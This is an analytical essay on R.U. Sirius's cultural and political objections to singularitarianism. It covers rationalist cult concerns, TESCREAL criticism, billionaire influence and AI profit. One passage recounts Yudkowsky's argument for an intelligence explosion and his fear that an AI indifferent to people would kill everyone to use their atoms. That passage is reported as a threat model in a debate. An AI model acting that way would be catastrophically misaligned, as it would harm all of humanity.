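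In his 2023 conversation with Torres, Sirius recalled someone involved in LessWrong coming up to him at a singularity conference, and said that "it felt something like being approached by a cult". He then asked whether Torres had found actual cult-like behaviour, such as worship of a leader or communities arming themselves. Torres made the stronger charges, calling effective altruism "sort of a cult" and repeating an unnamed person's view that the Bay Area rationalists were an apocalypse cult.

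Singularitarians have several answers to the charge that their movement is a religion. Matthew Bailey insisted in an *h+* article that the singularity is not a religion. Cannon (2011) agrees with him in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, but adds that it is compatible with religious views. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* even calls the singularity atheist, on the grounds that science will give people real powers in place of God's imaginary ones. This reply rejects the supernatural but still promises godlike power, which is much of why the singularity is compared to religion. James Hughes points out in IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that singularitarians disagree among themselves. Those who expect a superior intelligence to solve all of humanity's problems suddenly and soon may be a minority.

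Yudkowsky told Horgan that nobody can forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people". Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how much each improvement in an AI helps it to find the next one. Suppose an improvement of size δ leads to another of size kδ, then to one of k²δ, and so on. If k stays below 1, the improvements shrink and the process fizzles out. At a constant k of 0.5, they add up to only twice the first one. If k stays above 1 for long enough, each improvement is larger than the last, and the AI may become superintelligent. Because k does not depend on the religious feelings of the forecast's supporters, this is a good answer to critics who dismiss the forecast because of who believes it. But it largely fails to answer Sirius, who was agnostic about the forecast and objected to the believers' certainty.

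In *Cultish Countercultishness*, Yudkowsky argues that groups do not divide neatly into cults and non-cults, and that people should look at each worrying habit separately. He says he spends a lot of time worrying that singularitarianism could become a cult. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, he compares resisting a group's slide into cultishness to running an air conditioner, since the house warms up again as soon as somebody switches it off. He adds that calling a cause "rationality" does not protect a group. He wrote both essays in 2007, so Sirius's impression of LessWrong would not have surprised him.

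Later events strengthened this worry. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 report by Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, draws on interviews with ten people connected with rationalist groups. Brennan found the community as a whole "remarkably functional" and Yudkowsky uninterested in leading a cult. But perhaps half a dozen small groups within it had developed very strange beliefs, and Brennan reports links between one of them, the Zizians, and six violent deaths. Another, Black Lotus, was a Burning Man camp that combined the two ways of life Sirius had placed side by side in 2012. Former members described beautiful experiences there but also abuse, from which the camp's art and play did not protect them.

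Brennan's explanation also supports a joke Sirius made to Torres, that the theory of trillions of happy future people sounded like "dormroom stoned nerd brainstorms that just never ended", each step further from real experience. Sirius suspected that social media rewarded crankier ideas, but admitted that he could not prove it. Brennan found that groups did better when they had practical work to do, such as programming or building a dome at Burning Man, and worse when they spent hours analysing one another's minds. One interviewee described friends taking MDMA behind blackout curtains while discussing the implications of some idea. So there is evidence that isolation can make a group's thinking worse, although this does not refute any particular calculation about the far future. Sirius comes closer to objecting to the calculations themselves when he says that using statistics to value experience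 is "about as alienated from experience as you can get".

Sirius is less convincing about Yudkowsky and nuclear war. He told Torres that Yudkowsky was willing to risk a nuclear war, and most life on the planet, to stop AI from arriving too early. Since Yudkowsky would have at least an even chance of dying in such a war, Sirius half-seriously called him selfless and supposed that he loved the "blissful future humans" enough to sacrifice himself. But Yudkowsky had given Horgan a more immediate reason: he feared that an AI indifferent to people would kill everyone, including children whom charities had just saved from malaria, because it could use their atoms for something else. If he is right about the danger, he can defend taking a grave risk for the sake of people alive now, without counting future people. His critics would have to show that he overestimates the danger or that his remedy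 would make things worse.

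## The objection to corporate and libertarian control

Sirius had been playing with the title *Steal This Singularity* for several months before the 2012 Summit, and until that day he had thought of it in political terms. His cultural objection to the singularity came later. In one paragraph of the essay, as reprinted by the Kurzweil Library, he argues that the transhuman future should not be "dominated by big capital and/or authoritarian ...". In his view, technology does not guarantee this, despite what "glib futurists" say, so people have to work for it deliberately through "programming and activism".

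The demand rests on the factual claim that technology does not inherently lead to any particular political outcome. In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) defends a similar claim against the account of AI given by companies and futurists, arguing that optimists and pessimists alike tend to presume that general AI is inevitable and evolves independently of anyone's political or economic aims. If human institutions shape the technology instead, the question of who owns it must be addressed before general AI arrives. In 2012, Sirius called the trend "extremely ambiguous at best". He later told The Tonearm that a person could stay more or less techno-optimistic while rebels were still using Facebook to organise, until the Arab Spring collapsed.

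### From free phone calls to Apple

Sirius had borrowed from Hoffman's *Steal This Book* before. In *Steal this millennium!* (2000), he interviewed Stew Albert, a Yippie and close friend of Hoffman's, after a film about Hoffman had flopped, and asked whether Yippie politics was still relevant. In the addendum on Mondo 2000's website, he argues that it is still relevant for its attitude that people should help themselves to whatever corporations leave lying around. Phone phreaks applied this attitude to the telephone company. Sirius counts them as the first hackers because, as John Draper observed, the phone system was a computer. He then links Hoffman to the personal computer through the phreaks and the blue boxes that funded Apple.

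That line ends awkwardly for a left-wing argument, because Jobs and Wozniak sold the boxes, and a device for cheating one large company helped to found another. Sirius knows this, and told Gillespie that Apple and Microsoft "didn't decentralize terribly much" and that Apple centralised "when the money came". In 2024 he said that Jobs had believed in his ideals but "believed in his own stash of money even more". The addendum also refers readers to an excerpt from *Did It! From Yippie To Yuppie* (Thomas, 2017), a biography of the Yippie Jerry Rubin with a title that describes a similar journey. This history supports the 2012 thesis better than it supports the boast that the Yippies started the digital revolution, because the people who made the early tools had the right attitude and big capital still took over.

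### Compound interest in a world of plenty

Sirius ended the 2012 essay by promising an entry on the "more sober political and economic implications". Acceler8or went on hiatus the following month. Mondo 2000's *Steal This Singularity Part 3*, subtitled *Bean Counters in Paradise*, discusses the economics, though less soberly than he had promised.

In 2008, a week or two after starting at *h+*, Sirius heard a scientist speak to 15 or 20 transhumanists in the back room of a Pizza Hut in San Jose. The scientist predicted that molecular machines would copy themselves and make almost anything very cheaply, that people would stay healthy indefinitely, and that each person might own a large piece of the galaxy. The scientist then promoted Alcor, a cryonics company that needed customers, and explained how cheaply an insurance policy would pay for freezing. Most of the talk was about how important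 it was to wake up, decades or perhaps a century later, with a lot of money in the bank. The scientist argued that frozen people should not count as legally dead, so that their savings could go on earning interest.

The joke depends on a contradiction. If machines can make almost anything at almost no cost, money buys little that people could not have anyway. It would still matter for whatever stayed scarce, such as the galactic real estate the speaker had mentioned, so this future would still have landlords. The Yippies' version of post-scarcity requires people to share what the machines produce, and nobody at the Pizza Hut seems to have raised that.

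In Sirius and Cornell's 2015 discussion on the Well, one participant wondered what would become of very old people if a financial bubble emptied their accounts and they could no longer afford to stay alive. Sirius replied that living takes "real wealth", not dollars, and that worries about jobs and pensions mostly showed an attachment to "legacy systems". He thought the real problems were water, energy and collapsing ecosystems. His reply dismisses those worries too quickly, because jobs and pensions are how most people now get their share of the wealth. If those systems fail before anything replaces them, many people can be left with nothing even when wealth is plentiful. The next day Sirius conceded part of this, saying that if extreme longevity came fast, it would strain both actual wealth and the existing systems for distributing it.

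Cornell, who described himself on Slashdot as "a sort of impure libertarian", answered differently. He told io9 that rich early buyers help make new technology cheaper and often safer for everyone else, as they did with digital watches. But people who wait twenty years for a cheaper longevity treatment may die in the meantime, a far greater loss than going without a watch. In the same interview, Sirius wanted radical technologists to make ending material scarcity, while improving the environment, their first priority and ending death their second. He also wanted the relief from suffering to be "well-distributed".

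### Libertarians, liberals and billionaires

Sirius is a leftist whose libertarian views mainly concern bodies. He told Gillespie that nearly all transhumanists believe in autonomy over their own bodies and brains, and that such autonomy might one day matter more than property. He shares that belief with Max More's extropians, but not their trust in markets. On the Well, he called More "well balanced and thoughtful". On distribution, he is closer to James Hughes's democratic transhumanists, who want elected governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone. He signed the "technoprogressive declaration" that Hughes and others released.

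Sirius once started a Revolution Party, which supported welfare, opposed corporations and favored as much individual freedom as possible. In 2025 he said that his Facebook profile probably still described him as left/libertarian, followed by the word "impossible" in brackets.

In 2008 he defended transhumanists against the charge that they were all libertarians. The science fiction writer Charles Stross had told *h+* that the movement was full of "socially dysfunctional libertarians" and minarchists, who want only a minimal state. Sirius told io9 that Stross was "about a decade behind" and guessed that most transhumanists were moderate liberals, libertarian only about enhancing themselves. *Transcendence* later classed about 54 per cent of them as progressive or left and 27 per cent as libertarian. On those figures Stross was wrong about the membership, but Sirius also told Gillespie that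 the libertarians and the radical leftists were loud, while the people in between preferred to talk about technology.

By 2023 Sirius was much more worried about who spoke for the movement. In 2015 he had mentioned Peter Thiel, the technology investor, without criticism, once as a libertarian supporter and once as a man who took growth hormone. In the 2023 conversation with Torres, he placed Thiel and Elon Musk among the "ruling class scary monsters and super creeps", a phrase adapted from a David Bowie album. He said such people had become the main public voice for human enhancement and had drawn in others who liked their politics. This does not contradict what he said in 2008, because a liberal majority has little say over a movement's public image when a few of its best-known supporters are billionaires.

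Sirius told The Tonearm he thought that Humanity+ had taken some money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. He said that people with an expensive project accept a billionaire's help because it won't happen otherwise, and "it all turns out to be part of the problem". Cornell had joked on Slashdot in 2015 that Thiel, "sadly", was not funding him or Sirius.

Sirius's explanation of the far right is less convincing. In 2023 he said that the neoreactionaries, who reject democracy, had mostly embraced transhumanist themes and then "became the alt-right". In 2024 he said that the message board 4chan had "pretty much single-handedly" created the alt-right. The second account puts little blame on transhumanism, but it is more damaging to Sirius's politics of pranks, because Anonymous, his example of irony joined to real action, came from the same board.

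According to a 2025 event notice on Mondo 2000's website, the San Francisco arts venue Gray Area had lost funding to "MAGA and Musky DOGE depredations". DOGE was the cost-cutting office that Musk led in the Trump administration. The 2012 essay had warned of big capital "and/or" authoritarian government, and Musk's role in that office combined the two.

### Defending the humane transhumanists

Sirius agreed with much of Torres's attack on the billionaires but doubted that it applied to everyone else. He guessed that most owners and programmers in Silicon Valley leaned towards transhumanism, and that few of them cared about trillions of future people. Torres accepted this but said that their worldview still looked a lot like longtermism, and that the acronym was meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements.

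Sirius also vouched for Ben Goertzel, whom Torres had made central to the bundle, as a humanist who wanted to lift everybody. Goertzel ran the magazine that published the conversation, so Sirius was hardly neutral. Torres readily agreed that humane transhumanists existed, but thought Hughes had little influence compared with Bostrom.

Hughes had already replied to the critique that summer in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), where he and Eli Sennesh argued that the acronym amounts to a conspiracy theory because it lumps together philosophies that contradict one another. This argument works against anyone who uses the acronym to describe what a typical transhumanist believes. It is weaker against Torres's claim about influence, since powerful people can borrow from several incompatible philosophies at once.

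In 2024, Sirius complicated the division between humane and inhumane transhumanists. He told The Tonearm that many of the transhumanists he knew wanted to bring the gift to the masses if they could, and otherwise to get "the hell out of here". He doubted that the billionaires had anywhere to go except underground.

Sirius also feared that anger at such people would turn into hostility to technology in general. He pointed out to Torres that a person who cannot walk relies on good technology and probably hopes for better. Torres had not seen much evidence of an overreaction, at least on social media, and Sirius answered, "You don't live near San Francisco". Both offered only impressions. They differed less than the exchange suggests, because Torres also wanted advanced devices for people who cannot walk, but "without the megacorps".

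### Who profits from AI

Sirius applies the same test to AI. Slashdot quoted him in January 2015 as saying that he had never managed to "work up a fear of the robot apocalypse". He told io9 that mainly well-off people were raising the alarm about superintelligence, while most people had more immediate threats or burdens to worry about. That may explain whose fears get into the newspapers, but it doesn't show whether the fears are justified. A machine that endangered everyone would also endanger people who had more immediate worries.

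His own fear was about data. When the host of the discussion on the Well imagined a world so complex that only AIs could manage it, Sirius answered that people already lived in "a sort of social/financial singularity" (Sirius and Cornell). He said hackers working for states, for big finance or for themselves had probably taken everyone's data. He thought this might be a reason to use very powerful AI, which could strengthen brittle systems and generate encrypted identities for everybody. He admitted that the details were "beyond my pay grade" and called for the cypherpunks, programmers who promote encryption as a defence against surveillance.

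In 2024, Sirius said that ChatGPT was "remix culture" rather than theft from writers and artists, and that people had always sampled their culture and turned it into something else. He accepted the objections to "the big companies that are making money from it" and to people who used it for bad work. When the interviewer quoted Douglas Rushkoff's remark that AI is "just another interface to capitalism", Sirius agreed.

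This separates the artist who plays with the tool from the company that sells it, but the two are hard to keep apart in practice, because every artist who remixes with the tool becomes one of the company's users. A musician who samples a record makes one new song, whereas a company that trains a model on millions of works has a product that can compete with all of them. Because Sirius objects to the profit, he would presumably accept the same training if a public body did it and gave the model away. An artist who wants the right to refuse the use of their work would still object, and the interviewer leaned towards that view.

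### What *Mondo 2000* kept quiet

Sirius's own magazine, *Mondo 2000*, is an uncomfortable test of his thesis. He told The Tonearm that the main people there had left-wing backgrounds but kept them "under the radar", because "being political was gauche back then". When he reread the magazine, he noticed how directly its libertarian columnists, Gracie and Zarkov, had declared their politics. A writer for *Artforum* mistook the editors for something like anarcho-capitalists, who would replace the state with the market, which was understandable because the libertarians were the ones who had been open about their views.

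Sirius recalled that everyone got along at the time and assumed "we could work out our differences later". By 2012 he was saying a decent outcome "requires some intentionality", which his magazine had put off in the 1990s, when he had readers and the future still seemed open.

His history of the period makes the problem worse. He said that deregulation began under Carter and that the Reagan administration's push for it "created the digital revolution". The hippies and radicals who wanted to build computers for the people mostly wanted the new companies to flourish, because the companies would get ordinary people online. Taken literally, this contradicts the addendum, in which the Yippies start the revolution. More plausibly, the counterculture supplied enthusiasts and deregulation gave businesses room to grow, though the US Defense Department had also paid for the network that the internet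 developed from. On this account, most left-wing enthusiasts had welcomed the businesses in, so big capital did not steal the digital revolution from the left.

Eloff also charges that the TESCREAL thinkers' ideas go back to *Mondo 2000* by way of *Wired* and the extropians' mailing list. He says that *Mondo 2000*'s 1992 *User's Guide to the New Edge* feels almost like a look into these thinkers' wildest fantasies. He argues mostly from resemblance and does not show that Bostrom, for example, took anything from the magazine. He also finds the *Mondo* crowd far less boring than its successors.

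Eloff's stronger point is about power. He writes that dreams of space and immortality are fine at 16, but probably not for a billionaire who can pursue them at everyone else's expense. Sirius could agree with that. But Eloff also puts "Fully Automated Luxury Communism", a left-wing form of post-scarcity, in the same class of "indulgent hopium". That criticism applies to the ideal Sirius took from the Yippies, and sharing the machines' output more fairly would not answer it.

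### What programming and activism could do

Sirius gives few details of either remedy. On the programming side he has mentioned encrypted identities, open-source projects and 3D printers that would let people make goods at home or in a town centre. He told Gillespie that the balance between centralised and decentralised technology was about "50/50". In 2025 he said that people need AI systems they manage themselves, because nobody who puts an AI device under their skin will want Apple limiting what they can think.

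Anyone can use tools of this kind. In the 1990s Sirius called the internet a great place for guerrilla warfare. By 2024 he thought it was a great place for right-wingers and mafias to wage it, and that "Putin's brain trust" had taken up the old tricks. His co-author Jude Milhon, known as St. Jude, had fully believed that their side could take over, but for him the idea had been "a riff".

Activism presumably means politics, but a critic on IEET's website argues that to control gene therapy or stop people printing rifles, even a social democracy would have to monitor every device and everyone who understood the technology. That would be a serious problem for Sirius, who fears authoritarian government as much as big capital. But the objection applies to rules about what people may make. A government could tax a company, break it up or fund a public alternative without monitoring what people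 make at home. In *Who Owns The Future?* (2013), written for The Verge, Sirius reported on one such economic proposal, Jaron Lanier's idea that Google and the government should pay people for their data. Lanier's proposal would share out some of the income but leave the companies in control.

By 2024 Sirius also blamed the public, telling The Tonearm, "It's not just the capitalists or the state, it's the people, too." A year later he doubted that people were kind enough to want plenty for everyone, even if technology could provide it. He thought enough people wanted bad things to happen to others to wreck anything utopian. If he is right, changing who owns the machines would make little difference until activists had won those people over.
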